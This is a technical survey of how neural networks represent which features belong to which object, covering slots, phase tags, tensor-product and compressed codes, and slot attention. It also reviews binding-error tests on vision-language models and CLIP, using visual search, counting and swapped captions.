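The number of slots limits how many objects a network can represent separately. A network with two slots and three objects to represent must either leave one out or put two in the same slot, where their features mix. In *Contrastive Training of Complex-Valued Autoencoders for Object Discovery*, Stanić, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2023) add that every slot has the same capacity, however simple or complex its object is. In *Rotating Features for Object Discovery*, Löwe, Lippe and colleagues (2023) object that dividing a representation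 into separate slots makes it hard to express uncertainty about where one object ends and another begins. The limit on the number of objects may matter less than it seems, since human working memory is generally thought to hold only about three to nine objects, according to a 2020 survey by Greff and colleagues.

The network also needs a way to decide which object goes into which slot. Two slots with the same weights, starting values and input compute the same result, so both end up with (1,1,1,1). The 2020 survey describes several ways to prevent this. A convolutional grid in effect assigns slots by location. Other networks fill their slots one after another, attending to a different object at each step. Others reserve each slot for one category of object, so they can't hold two objects of the same category. The most general slots aren't specialized for any content, so they need some form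 of competition for the input.

### Tags: synchrony and complex numbers

A network can instead keep a single set of feature units and tag each active unit with the object it belongs to. In von der Malsburg's proposal for the brain, the tag is when the unit fires. The triangle and top units fire together, and the square and bottom units fire together at a different time. A reader that responds only to simultaneous input receives (1,0,1,0) and then (0,1,0,1), so the same four units represent the two objects one after the other.

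Simulating the timing of every neuron takes a lot of computation and is hard to combine with the usual training methods. In *Neuronal Synchrony in Complex-Valued Deep Networks*, Reichert and Serre (2013) replaced each unit's activity with a complex number, which can be pictured as an arrow in a plane. The arrow's length shows how strongly the feature is present, and its angle, or phase, represents the timing. Units with similar angles represent features of the same object.

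Suppose the first object's arrows point right, at 0°, and the second object's arrows point left, at 180°. All the arrows then lie on one line, so a single number describes each arrow, 1 for the first object and −1 for the second.

| Scene | Triangle | Square | Top | Bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle at the top, square at the bottom | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Triangle at the bottom, square at the top | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
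| Triangles at the top and bottom | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The first two scenes now have different codes. But in the third scene, which the original four-unit code represents unambiguously, the triangle unit belongs to both objects, so its two arrows cancel and the triangles disappear from the code. At other angles, the two arrows add up to one that points between them and matches neither object. Greff and colleagues identify this difficulty with shared features as a general weakness of tagging schemes.

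A reader for "square at the top" can add the square and top arrows. If the features belong to one object, the sum has length 2. If they belong to two objects with opposite angles, it has length 0. Reichert and Serre thought it unrealistic that two strong inputs should have no effect at all, so they averaged this length with the ordinary sum of the arrows' lengths:

input = ½ |w·z| + ½ w·|z|

Here z is the list of complex activities and w the list of weights. The reader's input is 2 for features of one object and 1 for features of two objects with opposite angles. With more objects, the angles move closer together. If three objects are spaced evenly around the circle, mixing the features of neighbouring objects gives 1.5. With eight objects it gives 1.92, which is so close to 2 that a little noise could cause a binding error.

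Reichert and Serre trained ordinary networks on small black-and-white images, then converted them to complex numbers and started the phases at random. One set of images contained six horizontal and six vertical bars, and no hidden unit received input from a whole bar. After 100 rounds of passing activity back and forth, units along the same bar often had the same phase, although some bars shared a phase with others. For images with three shapes, they sorted the units by their activity into four groups, to match the three shapes and the background. They could then read out one object at a time, even from the upper layers. They gave examples instead of scores, and said that converting a trained network in this way did not work consistently.

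Later networks learned to use the angles during training. The Complex AutoEncoder, introduced in *Complex-Valued Autoencoders for Object Discovery* (2022), learns by reproducing its input, and its phases come to separate the objects without labels. Löwe and colleagues reported that it worked only on greyscale images of up to three simple shapes. They replaced each arrow in a plane with an arrow in n dimensions, which leaves more room for different directions but means that each layer holds n numbers for every feature. On images of four shapes, where the Complex AutoEncoder had failed, the new version separated all the shapes perfectly with six or more dimensions. It also found objects in photographs when applied to the features of a pretrained vision transformer.

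Synchrony can help with recognition too. *Enhancing deep neural networks through complex-valued representations and Kuramoto synchronization dynamics* (Muzellec, 2025) added a rule that makes units align their phases with one another. The resulting classifiers did better than ordinary ones on overlapping handwritten digits and noisy images. The spiking network in *From Cortical Synchronous Rhythm to Brain Inspired Learning Mechanism* (2026) can separate a square from a ring around it, which many coupled-oscillator systems fail to do, but it was tested only on simple artificial scenes.

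### Products

Adding each object's shape vector to its position vector doesn't preserve which shape goes with which position once a scene has a second object, but multiplying them does. In *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems*, Smolensky proposed using the outer product, which multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the other and arranges the results in a grid. The code of a scene is the sum of its objects' grids.

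If the vectors are (1,0) for the triangle, (0,1) for the square, (1,0) for the top and (0,1) for the bottom, a triangle at the top gives a grid with a single 1, in the cell for "triangle" and "top". Each of the four cells is then a unit for one combination. This is the local code, which Smolensky presents as the special case in which each vector contains a single 1.

Other vectors spread each object over several cells. Suppose the vectors are

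- triangle (1, 1) and square (1, −1)
- top (1, 0) and bottom (1, 1)

With one row for each entry of the shape vector, the grids for a triangle at the top and a square at the bottom add up to

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Row 2 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 − 1 = −1 |

To find the shape at the top, a reader needs a key that gives 1 when multiplied with the top vector and 0 when multiplied with the bottom vector. The key (1, −1) does this, since 1×1 + 0×(−1) = 1 and 1×1 + 1×(−1) = 0. Applying it to each row gives

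row 1: 2×1 + 1×(−1) = 1

row 2: 0×1 + (−1)×(−1) = 1

The result, (1, 1), is the triangle. The key for the bottom, (0, 1), gives (1, −1), the square. For the other pairing, only the last cell of the grid changes, from −1 to 1, and the same two keys return the square at the top and the triangle at the bottom.

Smolensky calls this operation unbinding. It is exact if the position vectors are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others) and each position holds only one shape. The network can reuse the keys for any shape, including a new one. The top vector itself would not work as a key here because it overlaps with the bottom vector, so it would return (2, 0), the sum of the triangle and the square.

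For two objects with shapes s1 and s2 at positions p1 and p2, the difference between the two pairings is

Δ = (s1 − s2) ⊗ (p1 − p2)

where ⊗ stands for the outer product. Δ is zero only if the objects share a shape or a position, and then the two pairings describe the same scene.

The drawback is that the grid can be as large as the local code. With ten independent shape vectors and ten independent position vectors, both have 100 cells. Smolensky argues for distributed vectors because they degrade gradually. A local code has no room for an eleventh position, but a product code can represent it with a vector that overlaps the others. Unbinding then returns the right shape with some of the other shapes mixed in. Similar positions can also have similar vectors, so what the network learns about one carries over to the next.

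An arbitrary label for each object can replace the position vector. If the labels are (1,0) and (0,1), the product of an object's features and its label fills one of two copies of the feature units, so the product code becomes a slot code, as Greff and colleagues note. A complex-valued tag is also such a label, because an arrow in a plane has two entries. Labels at 0° and 90° are independent and give exactly two slots, but labels at 0° and 180° are not independent, which is why the two triangles cancelled. A plane can hold at most two independent labels, so with three objects the code depends on the objects sharing few features.

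### Compressed products

Because the full product grows so quickly, researchers have developed versions that keep the result as short as the original vectors. One multiplies two vectors entry by entry, using vectors made up of 1s and −1s. Multiplying by the same vector twice changes nothing, so each vector is its own key. For the four-unit example, let

- triangle = (1, 1, −1, 1) and square = (1, −1, 1, 1)
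- top = (1, −1, −1, 1) and bottom = (−1, 1, −1, 1)

A triangle at the top gives (1, −1, 1, 1) and a square at the bottom gives (−1, −1, −1, 1), which add up to (0, −2, 0, 2). A square at the top and a triangle at the bottom add up to (0, 2, 0, 2) instead. Multiplying the first sum by the top vector, entry by entry, yields (0, 2, 0, 2). This doesn't exactly match the vector for either shape, but a reader can score it against each one by multiplying the matching entries, adding the products and dividing by four. The triangle scores 1 and the square 0, so the triangle is the shape at the top.

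These vectors were chosen to give exact scores. With random vectors of length D and n objects in the scene, the right shape scores about 1 and every other shape about 0, with random errors of roughly √(n/D). For two objects and 512 entries the error is about 0.06, and for ten objects it is about 0.14. The code has no fixed limit on the number of objects, but each added object increases the error.

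*A Neuro-vector-symbolic Architecture for Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices* applies such codes to visual puzzles. Each object has one of 5 types, 6 sizes, 10 colours and 22 positions, and the code represents each of the 6,600 combinations as a product of four 512-entry vectors. A network trained to produce these codes from images generalised well to new sets of familiar objects but not to new combinations of attribute values within one object. This is likely because the product for "red square" resembles neither the vector for "red" nor the product for any other red object, so training on other red objects helps little. Mixing products and sums raised accuracy on new combinations to as much as 72%, which again suggests that the additive part of a code supports generalisation and the conjunctive part supports binding.

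The table compares the cost of these codes for objects with four attributes of ten values each.

| Code | Numbers needed | What happens with too many objects |
|---|---|---|
| Slots | 40 per slot | an object goes missing or shares a slot |
| Complex-valued tags | 80 | angles crowd together, shared features blend |
| Outer product of all four attributes | 10,000 | no loss if the vectors are independent |
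| Compressed product | chosen length, such as 512 | noise grows with each object |

### Finding the groups

All of these codes need something to sort the features by object. A network that receives only (1,1,1,1) cannot fill two slots correctly, because that input does not specify which features belong together. Dividing the input into objects is therefore a separate task, which Greff and colleagues call segregation. For images, it is close to segmentation in computer vision. It can be difficult because some pictures allow several consistent interpretations and the right division can depend on the task. Reichert and Serre's network divides the input and records the grouping at the same time, because the interactions that set the phases also form the groups.

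In their 2015 paper, Greff and colleagues treated segregation as a clustering problem, grouping pixels that help to predict one another. Part of a square helps to predict its missing corner, but a nearby triangle does not. To measure predictability, they used a denoising autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs a clean version from it. They trained it to remove random noise from images of single objects. Their algorithm, reconstruction clustering, then works on images of several objects as follows:

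1. Choose the number of clusters and divide each pixel among them at random, in shares that add up to 1.
2. For each cluster, multiply the image by that cluster's shares and run the result through the autoencoder, which predicts the whole image from that part.
3. For each pixel, increase the share of the clusters that predicted it well.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the shares settle, which usually takes five to ten rounds.

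In step 3, a cluster's new share of a pixel is the probability it gave to the pixel's true value, divided by the total over all clusters. If a pixel is white and two clusters predicted white with probabilities 0.9 and 0.3, their shares become 0.75 and 0.25. At the end, the autoencoder's short code for each cluster describes one object, so the clusters act as slots. The information for the grouping comes from the pixels, where the objects are still separate.

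Greff and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 images from each of six artificial datasets. The score is 1 for a perfect grouping and 0 for a grouping no better than chance, and it ignores background pixels and pixels where objects overlap. The table gives the scores of the best autoencoder they found for each dataset.

| Images | Trained on single objects | Trained on several objects |
|---|---|---|
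| Six horizontal and six vertical bars | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Three simple shapes | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| Two overlapping pixel patterns | 0.89 | not tested |
| Eight corners, four of them forming a square | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Three handwritten digits | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| One handwritten digit and one shape | 0.55 | 0.26 |

The first column is the easier case, because the autoencoder can learn what belongs together from images of single objects. Training on images of several objects removes that help, and it worked only when each pixel was assigned entirely to its best cluster. When clusters shared pixels, they gradually became identical. The results also depend on the number of clusters, which matched the number of objects for most datasets. If the number of objects is unknown, the algorithm has to be run with several values and the results compared.

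They also tested an autoencoder trained on digits with images of objects it had never seen. It grouped letters and circles as a person would in only some examples. It seemed to group mainly by closeness, with a slight preference for vertical neighbours, which probably reflects the shape of digits. The network was not told which pixels were next to each other, so it must have learned this from the data. The test used a few pictures and had no score, so it shows only that such a method can sometimes group unfamiliar objects.

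### Slot attention

Slot attention, which Locatello and colleagues introduced in 2020, performs a similar clustering on the feature vectors of a network instead of on pixels. Singh, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2026), in *Evaluating Object-Centric Models beyond Object Discovery*, summarise it as an iterative refinement. An encoder turns the image into a grid of feature vectors, and a small number of slot vectors start from different random values. In each round, every cell of the grid computes a matching score with every slot. The network turns a cell's scores into shares that add up to 1 across the slots:

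share of slot k = e^(score k) / (sum of e^(score) over all slots)

A cell with scores of 2 and 0 for two slots gives them shares of 0.88 and 0.12. Each slot then updates its vector from the cells, weighted by its shares, and the next round begins. Because each cell's shares add up to 1, a larger share for one slot leaves less for the others. The slots therefore compete for cells, which encourages them to settle on different objects. In ordinary attention, each slot's weights add up to 1 over the cells instead, so two slots can give most of their weight to the same cells.

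The network usually learns by reconstructing its input from the slots, without labels for the objects. *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) describes how later versions extended the method to video and photographs. One of these, DINOSAUR, reconstructs the features of a pretrained vision transformer instead of the image. For photographs, researchers typically use seven slots.

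Slot methods are no longer the best way to find objects. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, compared them with general segmentation models on artificial scenes of 11 to 23 realistic objects. On a measure of overlap between predicted and true outlines, the best slot method scored 29.9, even after training on similar scenes. Two segmentation models without such training scored 63.8 and 69.7. The segmentation models had one advantage, since they learned from images with marked outlines and the slot methods did not. Rubinstein and colleagues conclude that separating objects is largely solved, and that the open questions are how to choose the relevant object and what separating them is useful for.

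Singh and colleagues tested how useful the slots are for answering questions about images. They connected several slot models to language models and trained each combination in the same way. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with the language model Qwen2-7B. GQA and VQAv2 contain varied questions about photographs, and the questions in POPE are about whether a particular object is present.

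| Visual input | GQA | POPE | VQAv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 40.3 | 65.1 | 45.8 |
| DINOSAUR with DINOv2 features, 7 slots | 56.3 | 82.5 | 66.2 |
| Singh and colleagues' own slot model, 7 slots | 58.3 | 82.7 | 69.9 |
| DINOv2, 196 patch tokens | 61.8 | 83.3 | 74.9 |

Seven slots nearly match 196 patch tokens on the simplest questions but fall further behind on the others. That is a good result for such a compact code, but it provides no evidence that explicit slots improve the answers.

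*Lost in the Slots* (Dev, Sahdev and colleagues, 2026) used a similar design and reached a more negative conclusion about slots. The gap between patch tokens and slot methods was largest on a test of locating an object from a description, where DINOv2 patch tokens scored 67.4 and the best slot method scored 45.1. The gap widened with better language models. The limit of seven slots does not explain it, since going from 7 to 144 slots raised one method's POPE score only from 82.3 to 83.2, while patch tokens scored 86.8.

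Part of the loss comes from the way a slot stores its object. Dev and colleagues kept the regions a slot method had found but replaced each slot's vector with the average of the DINOv2 patch features in that region. A simple readout then identified the object's category 61.2% of the time, up from 49.1%, and question-answering scores rose too. With these averaged vectors, the method with more accurate regions also gave better answers. Good segmentation therefore helps, but slot attention loses some of the benefit when it encodes the objects.

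They also tested how well each method could tell whether two patches belonged to the same object. For small objects, a probe on the patch features, like the one Li and colleagues trained, correctly classified 79.2% of pairs, compared with 74.7% for the best slot method. For large objects, one slot method did better than the probe, with 75.4% against 71.1%, but the others did not. This fits Singal's finding that such probes struggle to link distant patches, and suggests that explicit grouping can still have an advantage for objects that cover much of the image.

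### Identifiers that language models learn

Some models learn a grouping code that nobody designed. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) studies how language models keep track of facts such as "Box Z contains the coffee" and "Box M contains the stone". The box and its contents have separate tokens, so their representations are not mixed, but the model still has to represent which go together. Feng and Steinhardt propose that it marks both members of a pair with the same binding identifier, an abstract label that is independent of the words. To answer a question about Box Z, the model retrieves the item with the same identifier. When Feng and Steinhardt swapped the activations of the two items, the model still paired each item with its original box, so it was using the label and not the item's place in the text.

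In a version of the four-unit example, a text says that the triangle is at the top and the square is at the bottom, and each token has two extra units for the identifier.

| Token | Feature units | Identifier units |
|---|---|---|
| Triangle | (1,0,0,0) | (1,0) |
| Top | (0,0,1,0) | (1,0) |
| Square | (0,1,0,0) | (0,1) |
| Bottom | (0,0,0,1) | (0,1) |

The identifiers are added to the tokens, so the code would become additive if the network summed the tokens. The features would then sum to (1,1,1,1) and the identifiers to (2,2) for both pairings, so the sum would not distinguish the pairings. Binding identifiers therefore work only while the tokens remain separate.

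*Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) reports that a small part of a language model's activity mainly encodes the order in which items appear, and that changing that part changes which items the model pairs. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) finds that such a positional signal works well for items near the beginning or end of a text but becomes unreliable in the middle, where models also use the content of the paired word or a direct pointer to the answer. It finds this mixture in nine models, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on ten tasks.

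### Position as an identifier for objects in images

Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, looked for a similar code in Qwen2-VL-7B, a vision-language model. They showed it a picture of several coloured shapes and a caption that described all but one, and the model had to describe the remaining one. Around layer 19, the model's activity at the end of the caption represented where the remaining object was. In layers 23 to 27, it represented the object's colour and shape. The model seems to find the location first and then use it to look up the features.

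To identify the parts responsible, they copied activity from one picture to another and measured the effect on the answer. They found two groups of attention heads, the units within a layer that move information between tokens. One group, mainly in layers 18 to 21, computed the target object's location, and the other, in layers 21 to 27, retrieved its features from the matching patches.

A second experiment tested whether location serves as the identifier. An attention head selects a patch by comparing a query vector with a vector supplied by the patch, called a key. Assouel and colleagues calculated the average difference between the keys at two positions in the picture, then used it to swap the positions encoded in two objects' keys, leaving the patches' other information unchanged. When they did this in layers 21 to 28 and asked the model for the colour of one object, it gave the colour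 of the other in 93% to 99% of cases. The same change in earlier layers had much less effect.

The identifiers become weaker when objects share features. On a grid of nine objects, the model described the missing one correctly 99% of the time if every object had its own colour and shape, and 89% if the objects were the nine combinations of three colours and three shapes. With 16 objects, the corresponding figures were 79% and 59%. For the scenes with shared features, Assouel and colleagues then replaced the model's activity at layer 18 with the average activity for the same target position in the easier scenes. Accuracy rose to 94% with nine objects and 70% with 16, closing about half of the gap in each case. Weak position signals therefore cause some of these errors. Assouel and colleagues do not know what weakens the signals, and they studied a single model on simple grids.

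Dev and colleagues found signs of the same mechanism with photographs. They asked questions such as whether a person was to the left or right of a car, and measured how strongly the language model's activity correlated with the position of the object in question. The correlation reached about 0.25 in layers 21 to 24 with patch tokens, but with slots it appeared later and stayed below 0.13. The slot vectors also encoded position poorly, so the language model may lack the information it needs to form such an identifier.

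## Binding errors in trained vision-language models

Probe results don't settle whether a network's answers reflect which features belong together. Psychologists developed tests for binding errors in people decades before vision-language models existed, and most tests of the models copy those designs.

### Brief viewing and visual search in people

The classic demonstration of binding errors in people is *Illusory Conjunctions in the Perception of Objects* (Treisman and Schmidt, 1982). People who see a green square and a red circle may report a red square if they have to judge quickly or another task occupies their attention. They can avoid these errors when they are able to attend to the objects one at a time.

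Treisman and Gelade (1980) studied the same limit using visual search, in which a person reports whether a target is present among other items, called distractors. In feature search, the target has a feature that no distractor has, such as a red T among black Ts. In conjunction search, the target shares one feature with each kind of distractor, such as a red T among red Ls and black Ts. The number of distractors has little effect on how fast people find the target in feature search, but each added distractor slows conjunction search. Treisman and Gelade concluded that vision registers simple features everywhere at once, but that joining them into objects requires attention, which moves from place to place.

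In *Do vision-language models search like humans?*, Wick (2026) reanalysed a later set of 75,910 trials from 9 or 10 observers. Ten more items in a conjunction display added about 0.09 seconds to the search when the target was present and 0.26 seconds when it was absent. Confirming that there is no target takes longer because the person has to inspect more of the display. Accuracy stayed near 98%, since people could look for as long as they needed. When they have to answer quickly, accuracy falls as the display grows.

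Adding the items' codes together predicts the same difference between the two tasks. Suppose four units count red items, green items, Ls and Ts, and the target is a green L. A display of 25 red Ls and 25 green Ts gives (25,25,25,25), and adding the target gives (25,26,26,25). The only sign of the target is that the green count is one higher than the T count, a difference that a little noise can hide. In a display of 50 red circles, a green circle raises the green unit from 0 to 1, so it stands out at any display size.

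### Search, counting and description in 2024 models

In *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024) ran such tests on four of the strongest vision-language models of the time: GPT-4v, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5. A weaker open model, LLaVA-1.5, did very badly on the search and counting tasks.

The search displays contained 4 to 50 distractors, and half of the displays also contained a target. In the feature condition, the models had to find a green circle among red circles. In the conjunction condition, they had to find a green L among red Ls and green Ts. A second version used computer-generated solid objects, such as a red sphere among green spheres and red cubes. Each of the four sets had 1,000 images.

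All four models made no errors in feature search, whatever the number of distractors. In conjunction search, accuracy was about 90% with five objects and dropped substantially as more were added. The number of objects alone therefore doesn't explain the errors.

Campbell and colleagues compare the models to people who have to answer at a glance. The comparison is loose, because the prompts told the models to describe each object before answering. The models could therefore go through the display item by item, but they still made mistakes.

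*I Spy With My Model's Eye* (2025) found a similar gap when models had to name the quarter of the image that contained the target. Averaged over the four quarters, GPT-4o was correct 85% of the time when one feature marked the target and 41% when only a combination of shape and colour did. A Claude Sonnet model scored 68% and 37%. Guessing would give 25%. Some of these errors reflect a preference for certain answers. In the hardest condition, Claude chose the bottom left quarter 58% of the time.

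Campbell and colleagues asked vision-language models to count 1 to 20 objects. The models were very accurate up to about five objects, but accuracy dropped sharply from six. People reach their limit at about four to six objects when they estimate a number at a glance. The models did best when every object had its own colour and shape, worse when only colour or only shape varied, and worst when all the objects looked the same. Four image generators had similar trouble when asked to draw an exact number of animals or foods.

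Campbell and colleagues attribute the effect of similarity to interference, since objects that look alike use the same units. But errors with identical objects are not binding errors, because there are no features to swap. Presence units would also produce this effect, since seven red circles switch on the same units as one, while seven objects of different colours switch on seven colour units. Objects with distinct names may also be easier to keep track of in a written list. The result shows that models have difficulty keeping similar objects separate, which is related to the pairing problem but distinct from it.

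### Feature triplets

The third test measures binding more directly. The models had to list the objects in a scene, 10 to 15 of them in flat images and 8 to 12 in images of solid objects. Campbell and colleagues predicted errors from the number of feature triplets, which are sets of three objects in which one pair shares a feature and another pair shares a different feature.

A green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle form a triplet, because the first two are green and the last two are triangles. The scene contains yellow and it contains an X, so a model that loses track of the pairing may report a yellow X. With units that count, the code is

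| Objects | Green | Yellow | X | Triangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green X, green triangle, yellow triangle | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Green triangle, green triangle, yellow X | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The second scene is the only other one that gives these counts, and it contains the illusory yellow X.

Errors increased with the number of triplets and the number of objects. The score was the edit distance between the model's list and the correct one, the number of changes needed to turn one into the other. Omitting an object or misnaming a colour also raises the score, so it doesn't show how many errors were illusory combinations. The image generators also made more errors on prompts with more triplets.

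The result also doesn't fit a code that adds all the objects together. Four objects with four different colours and four different shapes contain no triplets, but their sum is compatible with 24 pairings of colour and shape. If the four objects are instead every combination of two colours and two shapes, there are four triplets, but only three collections of objects fit the sum. A model that had only the sum would therefore make more errors on the scene without triplets, but Campbell and colleagues found more errors with more triplets.

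Interference between separate tokens explains this better. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) compared the image tokens of the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B for 16 combinations of colour and shape. Tokens for objects that shared one feature were more alike than tokens for objects that shared none. The similarities correlated at 0.93 with the pattern expected if the model reuses the same feature codes across objects, and at 0.63 with the pattern expected if each combination has its own code. In a search task, the model's attention went mainly to distractors that shared a feature with the target.

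Suppose, as a simplification, that a model looking for a green L gives each token a score of 1 for being green and 1 for being an L. The target scores 2, and green Ts and red Ls score 1. Attention weights are proportional to e^(score), so the target gets about 2.7 times the weight of each distractor. With four distractors, the target receives 40% of the attention. With 49, it receives 5%, and attention mostly combines green from the Ts with L-shapes from the red letters, even though the letters were in separate tokens. A model can avoid this by learning larger differences between scores.

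In their last experiment, Campbell and colleagues tested whether models would do better when shown fewer objects at once. Each of 200 puzzles had a source pair of objects and two target pairs, and the model had to choose the target pair with the same relations, such as "same shape, different colour". The model saw either one image with all three pairs or a separate image for each pair. GPT-4v named all the features correctly in 85% of puzzles with one image and 100% with separate images, and the share of puzzles it solved rose from 91% to 99%. Gemini named all the features correctly in both conditions but solved only 56% of the puzzles with one image and 60% with separate images, so its errors did not come from confusing which features went together.

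A similar failure occurs with grids of patterns. Huang and colleagues report a 2024 test in which a model, asked to describe one cell of a puzzle grid, answered "a triangle with an X inside", merging elements of two neighbouring cells. Such errors became much rarer when the researchers gave the model each cell as a separate image.

### Newer models

Models have improved greatly on the simplest of these tests. Wick repeated feature and conjunction search with a red T as the target and displays of 4 to 32 letters. Every model had perfect accuracy in feature search. The table gives each model's accuracy on 50 conjunction search displays of 32 letters.

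| Model | Correct with 32 letters |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% |
| o4-mini | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with extended thinking | 98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98% |

Half the displays contained the target, so chance accuracy is 50%. Almost all the errors were misses, in which the model answered that there was no red T when there was one. An illusory conjunction would be the opposite error, reporting a red T that is absent. The weaker models seem to have failed to find the target, and outright confusion of features was rare.

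GPT-5.5 wrote more reasoning text as conjunction displays grew, about five more tokens per added letter when the target was present, but not as feature displays grew. Human search times follow a similar pattern, except that people take longest when there is no target, while GPT-5.5 wrote most when there was one. Claude Opus 4.8 was just as accurate with a median of about five tokens per trial, so a model can solve the task without going through the letters in writing.

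Both models also did well when colour didn't help, as in finding a black T among black Ls. When Wick asked them to count one to four Ts among Ls, Claude was right 96.7% of the time and GPT-5.5 99.3%. The 2024 models began to fail at six objects, so this test, which stops at four, doesn't show whether the newer models have passed that limit.

Claude failed on one task that doesn't require pairing features. It had to say whether there was a tilted bar among vertical ones. When all the bars were vertical, it was right only 51 times out of 100, because it often reported a tilted bar. GPT-5.5 made no mistakes on this task but wrote much more before answering. A vision-language model can therefore report something absent for reasons other than a binding error.

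Harder counting tasks still cause errors in 2026 models. In *Diagnosing the Reference Gap*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.4 mini. One task was to count the shapes of a given kind, such as triangles, among many outlined shapes. Printing a number on every shape improved accuracy by 6 to 17.5 percentage points, although the shapes did not change. It also improved accuracy by 9 to 23.5 points in all six versions of Qwen3-VL that they tested, which ranged from 2 billion to 235 billion parameters.

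Wick tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and Chen and colleagues tested slightly older or smaller models, so neither study covers the strongest systems released since. Wick also used only letters and bars, with 25 trials for each combination of conditions. The results show that binding failures in simple search are not a permanent feature of vision-language models, but they do not show how the strongest models handle crowded photographs.

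### Swapped captions

CLIP scores how well a caption matches an image, so researchers can test binding more directly. They show the model an image of an orange square and a blue triangle, along with a correct caption and one that swaps the colours. If the model matches colours and shapes without registering which colour belongs to which shape, the two captions score about the same.

Lewis and colleagues (2022) tested whether CLIP binds concepts, using controlled scenes with two objects. Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) compared images with altered versions of their captions and concluded that CLIP often behaves like a "bag of words", a list of words without order or grouping. In one task from their benchmark, ARO, a model chooses which of two captions attaches the attributes to the right objects in a photograph. CLIP is right 63% of the time, and chance is 50%.

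These tests do not show whether the image vector, the caption vector or the comparison loses the pairing of attributes with objects. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) separated the three in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*. They repeated the swapped-caption test on three sets of computer-generated scenes, then trained linear probes to name the colour or other attribute of a given object from the image vector or the caption vector alone. They tested the probes on combinations absent from the training data.

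| Scenes | CLIP chooses the right caption | Probe on image vector | Probe on caption vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | 58% | 96% | 100% |
| PUG:SPAR | 53% | 99% | 99% |
| PUG:SPARE | 50% | 95% | 100% |

Chance is 50% for the captions and 12% to 25% for the probes. Each vector therefore contains the pairing in these two-object scenes, but CLIP's own comparison hardly uses it.

This can happen, for example, in a code that adds two units to the four-unit code. The image encoder records the pairing in the fifth unit and the caption encoder records it in the sixth, each using 1 for one pairing and −1 for the other.

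- image: (1,1,1,1,1,0)
- right caption: (1,1,1,1,0,1)
- swapped caption: (1,1,1,1,0,−1)

The dot product of the image's code with the caption's code is 4 for both captions. All three codes contain the pairing, but the image stores it in the fifth unit and the captions store it in the sixth, so the dot product never multiplies those two units together. If a linear layer moves the caption's sixth unit to the fifth position, the right caption scores 5 and the swapped one scores 3.

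Koishigarina and colleagues trained such a layer on CLIP's caption vectors and left the rest of the model unchanged. Accuracy on the swapped captions rose to 94–97%. The image and caption probes' directions also became much more alike. For CLEVR, their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, rose from 0.20 to 0.75.

The gain was smaller on photographs. The layer raised CLIP's score from 63% to 69% on the ARO attribute test and from 62% to 74% on SugarCrepe, a test of swapped words. Retraining all of CLIP on swapped captions gave scores of 71% and 75%. The layer also made CLIP slightly worse at classifying images of single objects.

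High probe scores need careful interpretation, because Koishigarina and colleagues trained encoders only to list the attributes in a scene, and probes still recovered the pairing 66% of the time from images and 85% from captions. The image vector also holds less information about the pairing as scenes become more crowded. Probe accuracy for images fell from about 90% with two objects to about 60% in the most crowded scenes, while accuracy for captions stayed above 80%. Other probing studies found similar losses in pooled image codes.

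Uselis and colleagues investigated why CLIP's two encoders fail to agree. They trained a simple network to predict CLIP's vector for a scene from a list of its objects, then tested it on scenes made only of new combinations of colour and shape. The predicted vectors contained the right colours and shapes with over 80% accuracy once training covered more than 30% of the combinations. For images, however, the right objects could be identified from them less than 20% of the time. CLIP seems to encode each combination in its own way, so the two encoders learn no common rule from familiar objects that they could apply to unfamiliar ones.

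This result is compatible with the success of the probes on new combinations, because reading the colour of a cube from a vector is easier than predicting the whole vector, and a probe can succeed by using a small, regular part of the code. Together, the two results suggest that CLIP's vectors are regular enough for a probe to read the pairing, but that most of what distinguishes one object from another is specific to the combination.

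### Other explanations

*Image resolution.* A model that cannot see small shapes clearly will do badly at conjunction search, however it represents the features. The comparison with feature search in the 2024 tests does not rule this out, because the targets there were marked by colour, which survives blurring much better than the difference between an L and a T. Wick tested the effect of resolution by blurring displays of 16 and 32 letters. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 found the target even when each letter was a smear a few pixels wide. GPT-5.5 also wrote at least as much about sharp displays as about mildly blurred ones, so resolution is not what makes the task laborious for it. But these two models hardly ever fail, so the control provides little evidence about why GPT-4o did.

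Splitting an image into parts doesn't settle the question either, because each object may then get more pixels as well as fewer neighbours. Huang and colleagues found that higher resolution increases the pairing information in CLIP's pooled code, so low resolution probably accounts for some of the errors in older models.

*What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (Chodavarapu, 2026) tested whether LLaVA-1.5 could tell if a colour was present in scenes of one to five simple shapes. The error rate rose from 6% with one shape to 42% with five, although the question does not require matching colours to shapes. For a weak model, errors that increase with the number of objects are therefore poor evidence of a binding problem. This objection applies less to the 2024 tests, because the models there made no errors in feature search with 50 distractors.

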